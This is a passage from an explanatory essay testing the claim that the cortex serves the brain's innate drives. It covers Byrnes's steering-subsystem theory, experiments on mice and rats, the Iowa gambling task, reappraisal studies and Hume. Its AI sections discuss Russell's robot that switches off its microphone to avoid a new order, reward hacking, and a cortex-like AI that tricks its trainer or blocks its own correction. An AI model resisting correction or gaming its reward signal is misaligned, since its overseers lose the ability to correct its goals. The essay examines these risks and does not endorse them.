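| Where it processes sight | Visual cortex | Superior colliculus, in the midbrain |
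| Where it processes taste | Taste area of the cortex | A relay in the lower brainstem |

The steering subsystem can also act by itself. When a dark shape expands overhead, a mouse runs without having to learn this response. The shape is usually a diving bird, which might kill the mouse before it could learn from experience.

This example also shows why each subsystem needs its own senses. For the reflex to work, the genome has to connect cells that detect the shape to cells that start the running. It can't use cells in the visual cortex, because experience determines which of them will respond to dark shapes. It can use cells in the superior colliculus, which is mostly innate. Byrnes thinks an engineer would have to include both visual systems, though some neuroscientists cite them as an example of evolution's clumsy design.

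Byrnes rejects MacLean's triune brain but admits that his own account resembles it. In Byrnes's account, however, neither subsystem is newer than the other, and even insects have something similar. In fruit flies, smell signals go both to a region that learns and to one that handles innate responses.

The proportions differ between animals. The telencephalon, which consists mostly of the cortex and striatum, makes up 22 percent of a frog's brain, 45 percent of a crocodile's, 79 percent of a chimpanzee's and 87 percent of a human's. Byrnes names Musk and the brain researcher Jeff Hawkins among those who describe the brain in a similar two-part way, and objects mainly to their talk of old and new brains.

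### How a drive can attach to an idea

Asterisk illustrates what the theory has to explain with the example of someone who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist they admire. Shame is unpleasant, so on Byrnes's account the steering subsystem must be sending a negative signal. Yet nothing in the hypothalamus or brainstem represents a scientist or admiration, and evolution could not have prepared a circuit for professional embarrassment.

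Byrnes's solution is a set of learned circuits he calls thought assessors, which he expects to be mainly in the striatum and closely related areas. Each one receives signals from many neurons in the cortex and learns to predict a single reaction of the steering subsystem, such as crying, goosebumps or the release of a stress hormone. One predicts how good or bad the current thought will turn out to be overall. There may be hundreds or thousands of assessors.

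Shame might develop like this:

1. A small child breaks something and an adult scowls and shouts. Innate detectors for faces and loud noises set off a reaction in the steering subsystem, which includes a faster heartbeat and a negative signal.
2. An assessor for this reaction receives input from the cortex. Connections from neurons whose activity helps predict the reaction grow stronger, and the others weaken. Before long, the sight of the adult's disapproving face is enough to activate the assessor.
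3. As the child grows up, the cortex forms more abstract concepts, such as "expert" and "mistake". Any that help predict the reaction gain influence over the assessor.
4. Years later, the grown child makes an error in front of the admired scientist. The assessor responds to that combination of ideas. Its output carries no information about science or status, only a forecast that a certain reaction is due. The steering subsystem combines this with other forecasts and with its own information about the body, and produces a blush and a negative signal.
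5. The negative signal makes the current thought less likely to persist, and the cortex moves on to another. When the person next prepares a talk, the idea of skipping a check on the figures brings on a little shame in advance. The idea of checking them does not, so it survives and guides what the person does.

The innate trigger in step 1 is a guess, since nobody has established what shame develops from. The rest of the sequence shows how a circuit that has no concepts could still attach a motive to a concept. Later events keep correcting the assessors, much as a reward prediction error corrects an estimate of value. If the scientist turns out to be relaxed about mistakes, the forecast of shame should fade.

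The steering subsystem doesn't always follow the forecast of overall value. In an experiment Byrnes cites, rats learned that a cue meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water. When they were later short of salt, the rats were drawn to the cue before they had any chance to learn that the salt would now taste good. He proposes that one assessor still predicted something bad, but another predicted the taste of salt, and a fixed rule in the steering subsystem makes that prediction attractive to an animal that lacks salt.

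Laughter is an easier case than shame because there is some evidence about its innate trigger. Byrnes thinks circuits in the hypothalamus detect a mixture of mild danger and general safety, as in a play fight. Asterisk reports that researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats. Human babies laugh at tickling and peekaboo. Over the years, an assessor could learn to predict the same mixture in increasingly abstract situations, until a pun or an awkward silence triggers laughter.

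### Cell types in the mouse brain

If the steering subsystem contains many separate innate rules, it should need many kinds of specialized cells, while a general learning system could repeat a few kinds. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, argue that recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons into types by their active genes, show this pattern. The diversity is greatest in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum. Neuroscientists had expected the cortex to be especially diverse, and one had estimated that it might contain as many as 1,000 types. Different areas of the cortex contain largely the same types in slightly different proportions, and the same is broadly true within the striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum.

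Chen and Macosko also compared how the number of types changes with the number of neurons in a region. For both groups of regions, they describe the relationship with a power law, meaning that the number of types is proportional to the number of neurons raised to some exponent. The exponent is below 1 for the learning regions, where types increase much more slowly than neurons, and above 1 for the steering regions, where types increase faster than neurons. With made-up exponents of 0.2 and 1.2, ten times as many neurons would mean about 1.6 times as many types in a learning region and about 16 times as many in a steering region.

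Their explanation is that a steering region grows by taking on new jobs. Swallowing, for example, requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order and in coordination with breathing, so that food doesn't enter the airway. A cell type suited to this job may be useless for another. The cortex, by contrast, can grow by adding copies of the same circuit, which would help explain how it doubled in size in the human line within about six million years of the split from chimpanzees.

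The atlases are good evidence that evolution built the two groups of regions differently, but weaker evidence that one steers the other. A brainstem that controlled swallowing, breathing and many other reflexes would need a wide variety of cell types even if it never sent the cortex a training signal. The thalamus also fits the division poorly, because it is one of the regions with diverse cell types, yet Byrnes has counted parts of it in the learning subsystem. The review is not an independent test of his theory, because Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and thank him for help with the writing.

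They also cite more direct evidence that the steering regions produce motives. Stimulating certain cells in rodents can cause thirst, itching or nausea. In a few people, electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus has caused despair, extreme generosity or shame. The human cases are rare, and stimulation can spread along fibers to other regions, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the deeper regions handle only bodily urges.

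### Loneliness and mating in mice

Two sets of experiments on the mouse hypothalamus show what an innate social drive might look like. In *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis* (2023), Liu, Rahman and colleagues kept female mice alone for up to five days and then gave them a companion. In most strains, mice that had been alone for longer sought more contact. The effect was almost absent in some strains and very strong in another, which suggests that genes influence the drive's strength.

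The team found neurons in the hypothalamus that were active while a mouse was alone and quiet when it had company. The neurons did not respond to hunger or physical restraint. Activating them with light made mice living in a group seek more contact and avoid the chamber where the stimulation took place. Silencing them made isolated mice less interested in company.

Other neurons nearby became active when the mice were reunited. Activating these neurons made the mice seek less contact, and the mice preferred the place where the neurons had been activated. The neurons send many fibers to the dopamine region of the midbrain, and being with other mice may train the rest of the brain through this route.

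Catherine Dulac, who led the study, compares the circuit to the brain's "counter" for hunger (The Transmitter, *soft touch quells loneliness in mice*). The mice seem to detect company largely by touch, so the circuit can respond to a simple bodily cue without any concept of a friend. But Zhao, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior*, found that the effects of isolation depend on sex and context, so the drive may not work the same way in every mouse.

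The mating experiments show even more clearly how little a drive has to represent. In *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating*, Salay, Tsao and Anderson (2025) activated a group of neurons in the hypothalamus of male mice. The males sang, as they do in courtship, and mounted whatever they touched, whether a female, another male, a ball or a toy mouse. They did so in the dark and with their whiskers cut, but not after the team numbed their faces.

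The team then recorded from 2,300 neurons in nine brain regions to find where the drive and the touch are combined. In one small part of the thalamus, about 40 percent of the neurons responded significantly more to the two together than to either alone, compared with 5 to 15 percent elsewhere. So an innate drive and a generic touch can produce what looks like social behavior. The drive itself can be almost unselective, and a male mouse normally finds a suitable partner because other circuits and cues narrow down the target.

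Neither study tested what happens between a drive and a learned idea, where the thought assessors are supposed to act. The closest thing to an assessor that researchers have observed is probably the amygdala in LeDoux's experiments, where it learned that a tone came before a shock. Asterisk adds that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of the region where flies learn associations. Both findings fit the idea of many specialized predictors, but tones and smells are much simpler than an idea like professional respect.

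Much of the theory therefore remains untested. Nobody has shown that the human brain contains hundreds of assessors, that they are where Byrnes thinks they are, or that human social instincts work through them. A convincing test might be to identify the assessor for one reaction, switch it off, and see whether learned ideas stop causing the reaction while its innate trigger still does. According to Asterisk, which is sympathetic to the theory, testing it properly would probably require huge brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

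### How fixed, and how blank?

Puberty, body fat and social dominance all alter the hypothalamus during life, which seems to conflict with its role as the innate subsystem. Chen and Macosko reply that these changes adjust the strength of an animal's existing drives, much as a program can update a variable without rewriting its rules. That seems right for puberty, which makes sex more important to people without teaching them what it is. But if the hypothalamus turned out to store many new associations, as the amygdala does, the division between the learning and steering subsystems would no longer match the anatomy.

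Another doubt is whether the cortex is as blank as "learning from scratch" suggests. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, in an article from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argues that animals owe many of their abilities to structures encoded in their DNA, and that human brains have circuits "primed and ready to learn language". Byrnes can accept much of this, because in his theory the genome sets the cortex's wiring plan and learning rules, and only the content comes from experience. He also thinks that the brainstem draws babies' attention to faces and speech, so some of the preparation for language might be in the steering subsystem. The remaining disagreement is about whether the genome also puts knowledge into the cortex. If it does, the 90 percent figure is too high, but drives could still steer a cortex that started with some knowledge.

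Curiosity is a more serious difficulty for premise 2 because the cortex might produce this drive itself. The cortex constantly predicts sensory input, and a reader of Byrnes's series suggested that curiosity could be a motive to make those predictions more accurate. Byrnes distinguishes between learning from wrong predictions, which the cortex certainly does, and wanting to avoid them, which would affect a person's choices. Someone who wanted only to avoid wrong predictions could sit in a dark room all day, yet people seek out new things.

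He agrees, however, that signals from the cortex probably help determine reward. He says it is partly a question of labels whether the connection that makes novelty rewarding belongs to the cortex or to the brainstem. This is a reasonable answer, but it weakens the anatomical version of premise 2. The remaining claim is that some innate arrangement, wherever it is, makes finding things out attractive. Musk's wish to understand the universe, which he described as a cerebral goal, would then depend on a drive just as his appetite does.

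### Two gears in one machine

Byrnes thinks that people's considered goals, like their urges, come from innate drives, even though people often feel that the goals are their own and the urges intrude from outside. He therefore rejects the picture of a struggle between a cortex that holds the goals and older structures that produce the urges. In his example of a hunger striker, the desire for food obviously comes from an innate drive, and he thinks the desire for freedom does too, though less directly. Otherwise it would be hard to explain why people starve themselves for freedom but not to get the wrinkles ironed out of banknotes. If the striker is asked why each reason matters, the answer eventually has to be that something just feels good or bad.

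The two desires still feel different, and planning and willpower seem to help the desire for freedom more than hunger. Byrnes argues that when people make plans about themselves, they think of themselves as others might, which engages social drives such as pride that support the desire for freedom but not hunger. So when reason seems to overrule instinct, one set of instincts could be getting more help from the cortex than another.

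Byrnes's argument about reasons shows that they must end somewhere, but not that they end in the hypothalamus or brainstem. A person might keep up a habit through repetition alone, for instance, as the value-free dopamine signal in the previous section suggests. His case for the location rests more on the rodent experiments, in which researchers have found cell groups in the hypothalamus for parenting and sociability as well as aggression.

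Byrnes compares the two subsystems to gears in a single machine. The cortex needs signals from the steering subsystem to pursue a line of thought for long, so it isn't an agent with plans of its own. The steering subsystem isn't an agent either, because it has no picture of the future and only turns inputs into outputs by fairly fixed rules.

This makes "servitude" a misleading word, because it implies a servant with wishes that the job may frustrate and a master who knows what they want done. If Byrnes is right, the cortex has no prior wishes for the drives to frustrate, and the steering subsystem couldn't specify a task. Premise 2 still holds in a plainer form, in which innate circuits determine which learned thoughts are worth acting on and send signals that train the cortex accordingly. Their power to override is more limited, because they depend on the assessors for most of their information.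 They might even let through a plan to alter the steering subsystem itself if the forecasts for it were good.

### Would an artificial cortex want anything?

Jeff Hawkins starts from a similar division, but he expects an artificial cortex to have no drives at all, whereas Musk hopes that a digital layer would take on human drives. In the *Jeff Hawkins* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hawkins compared the neocortex to a map, which people can use to get somewhere but which has no wish to go anywhere. He argued that the desire to survive comes from evolution, not intelligence, so a machine built like the neocortex would never conclude "I understand the world, therefore I care to live". He accepts that AI can be dangerous in the wrong hands, but he doesn't think an intelligent machine would turn against humanity on its own.

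Byrnes agrees that intelligence and motivation are separate. He points to intelligent psychopaths, who can explain what fairness requires without wanting to be fair. But he objects that nobody plans to build only a cortex. Hawkins conceded to Fridman that an artificial neocortex might not be useful without some motivation. The machine people use would therefore have something like a steering subsystem, and the machine's safety would depend on what that subsystem rewards.

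Hawkins's account of human beings is also hard to reconcile with his account of machines. Kirkus Reviews quotes him as writing that the neocortex lets people devote themselves to poetry or mathematics "in defiance of the old brain's genetic urging". But if the neocortex is like a map and has no goals, it can't defy anything, and the love of mathematics must come from somewhere else. Byrnes would say this love comes from the same subsystem as the urges it overcomes.

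Hawkins would add safeguards, and gives the example of his car, which follows his directions but brakes when it detects that it is about to hit something. Byrnes supports safeguards but doubts that they would be enough, since an intelligent machine, unlike a car, might look for a way around them. He borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If its owner comes over to ask for tea instead, the robot may switch off its microphone, because hearing the new order would stop it from fetching the coffee.

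## Which way control runs between cortex and drives

People can quiet a drive such as hunger with a weekly injection, roughly as Russell's robot uses its switch to silence its owner's order for tea. If the cortex can arrange this, premise 2 needs a stronger test than a list of the things people do for food and sex. Experimenters can instead remove an animal's cortex, or activate a drive beneath it, and watch what the animal does.

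### Animals without a cortex

Rats manage surprisingly well without a cortex. The forum essay *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?* draws on a 1990 review by the neuroscientist Ian Whishaw. Rats that had lost their cortex could still find their way by landmarks, solve simple problems and learn to avoid something that shocked them. But they had trouble controlling their tongues and jaws, cared less well for their young and stopped hoarding food. *The autonomic nervous system and the brainstem* describes an experiment in which rats missing 98.8 percent of their neocortex took no more trials than intact rats to complete the first stage of training for a food reward.

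Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, studied play, which is closer to a drive. They removed the cortex from newborn rats and later watched them wrestle. Pairs of these rats pinned each other about half as often as intact pairs did, and for less time, but they were as keen to start playing and played with the same overall vigor. When a rat without a cortex played with an intact one, pinning was as frequent as usual.

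The team suspects that the rats pinned each other less because they were clumsier and had a duller sense of touch. Removing only the parietal cortex, which processes touch, cut pinning by 65 percent, and numbing these rats' backs as well abolished it. Pellis, Pellis and Whishaw, in *The role of the cortex in play fighting by rats*, also found that rats without a cortex attacked and defended as often as intact ones. The cortex seems to matter more for adjusting play to who the partner is and what it is doing, for which rats need their prefrontal cortex, according to *The rough-and-tumble play of rats as a natural behavior*.

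In *Affect before diagnosis*, White (2026) recounts a class in which Panksepp asked 16 graduate students to watch two rats for half an hour and pick out the one without a cortex. Twelve wrongly chose the intact rat, mostly because the other seemed more curious and engaged. White concludes that the cortex restrains emotion rather than generating it. But if all 16 students had guessed, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 13.

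Rats that lose more than the cortex do much worse. In *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats*, Grill and Norgren studied rats whose brainstem was disconnected from the forebrain, including the hypothalamus. These rats stayed still and did nothing spontaneously except groom. Rats that keep the hypothalamus but lose both the cortex and the striatum don't eat spontaneously either. A rat's initiative therefore seems to depend on the hypothalamus and basal ganglia working together, and much less on the cortex.

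Humans rely more heavily on the cortex than rats do, and severe damage to it can leave a person with no sign of awareness. The closest human parallel to the rat experiments is hydranencephaly, in which fluid replaces most or all of the cerebral hemispheres before birth. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker reported that children with the condition smile, laugh, fuss and cry in response to events around them. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* takes this as evidence that human emotion doesn't require a cortex. White accepts that conclusion but notes that some of the children may have had a little cortex left.

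Rats clearly still want things after their cortex is removed, which suggests that the cortex isn't the source of an animal's aims. But the experiments show only that the drives can work without the cortex. They can't establish that the drives control the cortex when it is present.

Some evidence even suggests that the cortex controls the drives. Cats without a cortex fly into a rage at things that would barely bother an intact cat. People with damage to the pathways that run down from the cortex can burst into tears or laughter over almost nothing, sometimes while feeling the opposite emotion. Both suggest that an intact cortex holds these reactions back. White's brake is still a form of top-down control.

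### Switching hunger on

The most direct evidence for Musk's view comes from research on hunger. In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011), Yexica Aponte and colleagues made a group of neurons in the mouse hypothalamus sensitive to light. These are called AgRP neurons, after a protein they release. When the team activated only 800 of them, the mice began to eat voraciously within minutes. The mice ate more when the team activated more neurons, or activated them more frequently or for longer. They sought food, not water, and needed no training.

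*AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking* notes that these neurons promote food seeking even in mice that have already eaten their fill. It also notes that when researchers destroy the neurons in adult mice, the mice starve to death within days. Their cortex is undamaged, and presumably they can still recognize food, but that isn't enough to keep them eating.

These results leave two gaps. First, a person who has lost all appetite can eat by the clock because they know what will happen if they don't, and a mouse probably can't reason that far ahead. Second, the stimulation experiment shows that hunger controls the mouse's behavior, but not necessarily that it controls the cortex. Rats can eat without a cortex, so the mouse's cortex may have played little part in its eating.

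AgRP neurons also respond to what an animal expects. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* reports that they gradually become active as an animal goes without food, but fall quiet within seconds when it sees or smells some, often before the first bite. They stay quiet through the meal. The paper's title suggests that the neurons leave behind a chemical signal, NPY, that keeps the animal eating after they go quiet. In Byrnes's terms, the steering subsystem is acting on a forecast, so a part of the brain that could shape the forecast would have some influence over the drive.

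Stimulating the human brain shows a similar asymmetry. White reports that the surgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the exposed cortex of awake patients over several decades and reliably produced sensations, movements and fragments of memory, but not felt emotion. Stimulation deeper in the brain has made patients laugh with real amusement. This is good evidence that deeper circuits can start an emotion, but weaker evidence that the cortex can't, because a pulse of current may poorly imitate the pattern the cortex normally sends.

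### Knowing better and choosing badly

If the cortex needs signals from lower brain regions to make choices, people with damage to the area that combines those signals with plans should still reason well but make bad decisions. Antonio Damasio and Antoine Bechara thought they had found this pattern in patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. Some of these patients scored normally on intelligence tests but made ruinous decisions about money, work and friends.

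Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When an experience goes well or badly, the brain links it with the state of the body at the time, such as a racing heart. When a similar choice comes up later, the ventromedial cortex brings back some of that state, or the brain's record of it, and the feeling steers the person towards some options and away from others. Without that feeling, the patient can list the pros and cons of each option but has trouble judging how much each one matters.

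Bechara and colleagues tested this in 1994 with a card game now called the Iowa gambling task. Players draw 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card, but occasional penalties mean that players lose an average of $250 for every ten cards they draw. The other two pay $50 a card, and players come out $250 ahead for every ten cards. Healthy players gradually shifted to the $50 decks, while the patients mostly kept drawing from the $100 decks.

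In 1997 the team also measured sweating. Before healthy players could explain why the losing decks were bad, they began to sweat slightly when about to choose one, and they started avoiding those decks. The patients never developed this sweating response. Some of them worked out which decks were bad and kept choosing them, which seems to be what one would expect from Musk's argument if a cortex were cut off from its drives.

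Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this interpretation in 2004. They suspected the original questions had been too vague to detect what players knew, so they gave healthy people the same task and asked more specific questions. Players who chose well could nearly always report enough about the decks to justify their choices. A bodily hunch might still have helped them, but their performance was no longer a reason to think they needed one.

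The order of the cards is a second problem. The losing decks begin with a run of wins, so players first learn to prefer them and then have to reverse that preference. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the decks to remove the early run of wins, and patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people. In the original game, these patients may therefore have had trouble reversing a preference rather than feeling the risk.

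The patients' troubles outside the laboratory still need an explanation. They suggest that knowledge alone isn't enough for good decisions. But the damage is to the cortex itself, so their cases can't show what happens when an intact cortex loses its drives.

### Control from above

The cortex has the wiring to influence the circuits beneath it. *Topological atlas of the hypothalamus in adult rhesus monkey* reports that, within the prefrontal cortex, the front of the cingulate and the back of the orbitofrontal cortex have the strongest connections with the hypothalamus, and the only ones that run both ways. Some anatomists count both areas as limbic. The prefrontal areas with the most developed layers, which people rely on for abstract planning, have weaker links to the hypothalamus, so plans probably affect it largely through other brain regions.

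One of these pathways looks suited to switching emotional reactions on and off. According to *Anatomy and computational modeling of networks underlying cognitive-emotional interaction*, the back of the orbitofrontal cortex sends many fibers to clusters of purely inhibitory neurons inside the amygdala. Those clusters act on the central nucleus, the amygdala's main route to the centers that control heart rate and other bodily responses. No other area of cortex has this relationship with the amygdala. But *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* describes widespread projections in the other direction, from the amygdala to the prefrontal cortex, so we can't tell from anatomy alone which side usually prevails.

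Psychologists have tried to observe the cortex controlling emotion with a task called reappraisal. People lie in a scanner and see upsetting pictures. They just look at some of the pictures, and for others they think of a less upsetting interpretation, such as that a woman crying outside a church is at a wedding. People generally report feeling better when they reinterpret the pictures.

*Executive and semantic processes in reappraisal of negative stimuli* pooled 21 brain-scan studies with 437 participants and found more activity in several prefrontal areas during reappraisal, and less in the amygdala. A larger 2014 review by Jason Buhle and colleagues reached much the same conclusion. For years, many researchers took such findings to mean that the prefrontal cortex was calming the amygdala, and that it did so more strongly in people who were good at reappraisal.

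Sicorello, Zaehringer and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature*, tested that assumption on 40 sets of brain scans from 2,175 people. They compared three common measures of how well someone reappraises: a questionnaire, how much better the person felt during the task, and how far activity in the amygdala fell. The questionnaires were not clearly related to either of the other measures. People whose amygdala activity fell more tended to feel slightly better, but the correlation was 0.08, and a single study would need about 1,100 participants to detect it reliably. None of the three measures was associated with greater activity in the prefrontal regions thought to do the regulating.

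The team also looked more closely at its four largest studies, with 730 people. The amygdala responded to upsetting pictures, but reappraisal made almost no difference to it, and the data favored no effect by about 30 to 1. The supposed control regions were active both when people reappraised the pictures and when they simply looked at them. When the team left out one unusual study, these regions responded more to the pictures than to the reappraisal.

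This seriously weakens the idea that the cortex calms the amygdala directly, but does less damage to the idea of control from above in general. *Reappraisal-related downregulation of amygdala BOLD activation* found that amygdala activity drops only late in each trial, so averaging over the whole trial could hide the drop. People also differ in how strongly their entire brain responds in a scanner, which makes it hard to link any one region to a person's ability to regulate emotion. Sicorello and colleagues still think that scans can reveal how reappraisal works within a person. *Emotion regulation success involves systematic gradient-based reconfigurations of large-scale activation patterns*, also from 2026, looks for signs of successful regulation in a pattern of activity across the whole brain.

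Byrnes's theory suggests another way to understand reappraisal. When someone decides that the woman is at a wedding, the assessors respond to this new thought by forecasting something pleasant, and the steering subsystem reacts to that forecast as it would to any other. If this is right, the cortex influences the drives by controlling much of the information they receive, which can give it a great deal of power over them even if it never overrides them.

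### People who overrule their drives

Ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death in 1981, after going without food for between 46 and 73 days. They had eaten all their lives and food was within reach, so they overrode their hunger. Hunger pangs often fade after the first few days of a complete fast, which may make a strike easier to continue than to begin, but a mouse with working AgRP neurons would probably still not refuse food for 46 days on principle.

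It is harder to explain why the men kept refusing food despite their hunger. Byrnes would look for other drives. Loyalty, anger and pride could all have played a part, since the men belonged to a close group, joined the strike in turn and knew that their friends and enemies were watching. The strike ended that October, after relatives had begun to authorize medical treatment for men who had lost consciousness. A hunger striker can overrule his hunger only while he is conscious enough to refuse food or can rely on others to refuse it for him.

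Lifelong celibacy lasts longer and is usually less public. Nobody dies of it, so no physical emergency forces a person to give in to the sex drive. A monk who keeps his vow for 50 years may be serving a need to belong, a fear of punishment after death or a love of God that would itself need explaining. Monasteries help by providing company, routine and distance from temptation, which suggests that few people expect to keep such a vow by reason alone. Even so, people can resist the sex drive for a lifetime, so it has little power to overrule their decisions.

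When people use contraception, the cortex is still serving the sex drive. Sex became rewarding because it tended to produce children, but the reward depends on the sex itself, so people who use contraception still get it. Contraception also looks like a rebellion because it breaks the link between the drive and the result that made it useful in evolution. Some people do use contraception despite wanting children, perhaps to keep a career or avoid poverty, and then other drives probably outweigh that wish.

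Sugar and addictive drugs both exploit the fact that a drive can be satisfied without meeting the need behind it. Chen and Macosko describe refined sugar as a way of satisfying the drive for nutrition without being nourished, and compare it with reward hacking by AI. With cocaine or heroin, the reward barely depends on doing anything useful. Evolution corrects drives far too slowly to keep up with changes in the environment. Chen and Macosko give the example of caribou, which still migrate according to the length of the day although a warming climate has changed when their food plants grow.

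In addiction, the cortex seems to serve a drive rather than control it. The person plans, lies and goes without sleep to get the drug, all for a signal that no longer indicates anything good. People who want to quit often have to use one drive to control another. Disulfiram, for instance, makes people feel ill if they drink alcohol. Someone who takes it in the morning is using a fear of nausea to control what they will want in the evening.

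### Editing a drive

Appetite-reducing drugs go further, because they change the drive itself. Semaglutide and tirzepatide imitate GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal, and tirzepatide also imitates a second gut hormone. Both drugs act partly on the hypothalamus and brainstem, and people who take them commonly say they think about food less. In the SURMOUNT-5 trial, published in 2025, 751 adults with obesity took one drug or the other for 72 weeks. They lost an average of 20.2 percent of their weight on tirzepatide and 13.7 percent on semaglutide.

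The change lasts only as long as the treatment. In a follow-up to a semaglutide trial, people regained about two-thirds of their lost weight within a year of stopping. The drug seems to suppress the drive without lastingly changing it.

The effects may extend beyond food. In a small trial, also reported in 2025, 48 people with alcohol use disorder took either semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide craved alcohol less and drank less on drinking days, although they didn't drink on fewer days. Chen and Macosko point out that hundreds of cell populations in the steering subsystem carry the receptor for GLP-1, and that these drugs also act on parts of the learning subsystem involved in craving and responding to cues. So a single molecule can alter both the drive and what the brain has learned about satisfying it.

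People take these drugs because they want to live longer, move more easily or look different. A defender of premise 2 can trace each of those wishes to fear, comfort or the need for approval, which seems plausible. But the cortex favored those drives over hunger by exploiting a weak point in a circuit that had been training it since birth, and that circuit can't detect what the injection is for or retaliate.

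Because there are many drives and they often conflict, almost any action will satisfy at least one of them, which leaves the cortex a good deal of freedom. If the cortex can also suppress drives that interfere with what it is doing, then the claim that it serves the drives is compatible with it deciding which drives matter.

### The slave of the passions

David Hume defended something like premise 2 long before anyone had recorded from a neuron. "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", he wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He gave an argument for it, which goes roughly as follows:

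1. Reasoning either works out how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, or discovers causes and effects.
2. Arithmetic can tell a merchant what he owes, but it can't make him care about paying. Knowing what causes what only moves someone who already cares about the effect.
3. So reason can't produce a motive by itself.
4. Only a contrary motive can stop a motive, so reason can't defeat a passion by itself either.

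Hume thought that people often mistake a calm passion for reason, and so feel that their reason has overcome passion. Calm passions such as kindness towards children and the general wish for a good life can guide someone for years without causing much inner disturbance, so they are easy to overlook. Byrnes explains the hunger striker in much the same way, but he also says where in the brain the motives come from.

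That is a large addition. For Hume, a passion is more or less anything that moves a person to act, and it doesn't have to be innate or come from the hypothalamus. He could be right that reason never acts alone while Musk was wrong that the cortex serves the limbic system, because some motives might be learned and no longer depend on any particular drive.

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard doubts that having a desire settles what to do. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that people, unlike other animals, can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. A thirsty person can wonder whether to leave the water for someone who needs it more. The strength of the thirst doesn't answer that question, so the person has to decide by some principle. Korsgaard thinks the principle often comes from how people understand themselves, for example as a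 parent or a citizen.

Humeans have the obvious reply that wanting to live up to one's idea of oneself is just another passion. Korsgaard's best response concerns what it would mean to fail to do what one most wants. In a 1997 essay, she imagines a man who needs a course of injections to live past fifty but refuses because he is terrified of injections. Most of us would call him irrational, since he wants to live but won't take the means. But if what a person most wants is whatever he ends up acting on, then this man wanted to avoid the injections more than he wanted to live, and he has made no mistake. On that view, nobody could fail to do what they most want, so it makes no sense to say that reason serves our desires well or badly.

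I don't think this refutes Hume, who could measure a desire by something other than the choice it leads to. But it does show the problem with defending premise 2 by insisting that some drive was always behind the behavior. Suppose someone says that a monk keeps his vow because he needs to belong. If he still keeps it alone in a hut, they say he does it out of pride. If he tells nobody, they say he fears hell. Each explanation could be true, but if people can always name another drive afterward, nothing a monk does could count against the claim.

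The claim becomes testable when researchers can identify the drive separately from the behavior it is supposed to explain. The loneliness experiments in mice did this by tracing the drive to particular neurons. For the monk, a defender of the claim would have to name the drive first and then predict what would happen if it weakened. Defenders of pure reason would also have to commit to a prediction in advance, since "he did it on principle" is just as easy to say afterwards.

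Even a successful test might not change Korsgaard's view, because she is asking what justifies an action. A brain scan that found a drive at work during the monk's prayers wouldn't settle whether he should keep his vow. Musk's argument, however, is about causes. It could hold if people's principles developed from their drives, as long as the drives could keep correcting those principles.

### A cortex that undermines its trainer

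A clever cortex might prevent that correction, and Byrnes thinks an AI built on the brain's plan could end up with fixed values this way. A reader who raised the problem with him in 2020 thought the plan depended on how strong the cortex was relative to the circuits that train it. If the cortex became much stronger, it could probably trick those circuits, either to get more reward or to stop them from changing it.

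People do a little of both kinds of trickery, but the results differ. A system that tricks its trainer into giving more reward ends up like the addict, pursuing a signal that no longer serves its purpose. If it instead stops its trainer from changing it, it keeps its present aims and may pursue them very competently.

Byrnes welcomes some changes to his values and resists others, and he uses his present values to decide. When someone tries a new food and loves it, the deeper circuits have in effect given them a new goal, which he counted as one of the pleasures of life. But he would be reluctant to read nihilistic philosophers if he thought they might make him stop caring about the future.

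In *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* (2020), Byrnes considers a cortex that didn't resist the deeper circuits. A person with such a cortex would want whatever those circuits were set up to reward, and he suggests that the closest human example may be hedonism. Very few people are hedonists to that degree. Many would turn down an electrode that gave them constant pleasure, even though it would send the strongest reward signal possible. A defender of the argument could say that the thought of the electrode already feels bad, so the refusal still comes from the drives. That may well be true, but it means that the forecasts a person has learned can keep the drives from ever receiving the reward.

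Another reader noticed that we tend to side with the cortex. When someone holds on to their values despite a craving, we call it strength of character. With AI, people would be in the position of the craving. They would want the trainer's goals to override the system's own, so a system with strong character in this sense would be the problem. Byrnes only partly agreed, since people are happy to let their drives change some of their goals.

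Byrnes wasn't confident that designers could solve this by giving the system a motive to accept correction, partly because the motive might not survive learning. If someone whose whole aim is to please a god loses their faith, the aim no longer refers to anything. Similarly, a system that had learned to defer to its trainers could come to understand the world in a way that left "defer" or "trainers" without a clear meaning. Byrnes described this problem as possibly unsolvable.

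He also didn't think humans or animals provided strong evidence either way about whether the deeper circuits can make a cortex reliably pursue a goal chosen in advance. Nearly every child learns to talk, and he thinks these circuits help with this, so they can clearly direct some learning very reliably.

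## What ties the cortex to the drives, and whether an implant would tie AI the same way

The cortex may have some freedom to quiet or starve a drive, but it can't separate from the hypothalamus, because both sit in the same skull and depend on the same blood supply. Premise 4 assumes that a fast enough link would tie an AI to its user in much the same way, so a defender has to explain what ties the cortex to the drives and how much of that an implant would reproduce. Musk has never listed these ties, but at least five seem important. The AI in the table is the kind he described to Urban, a customized system that runs in the cloud and reaches its user through the implant.

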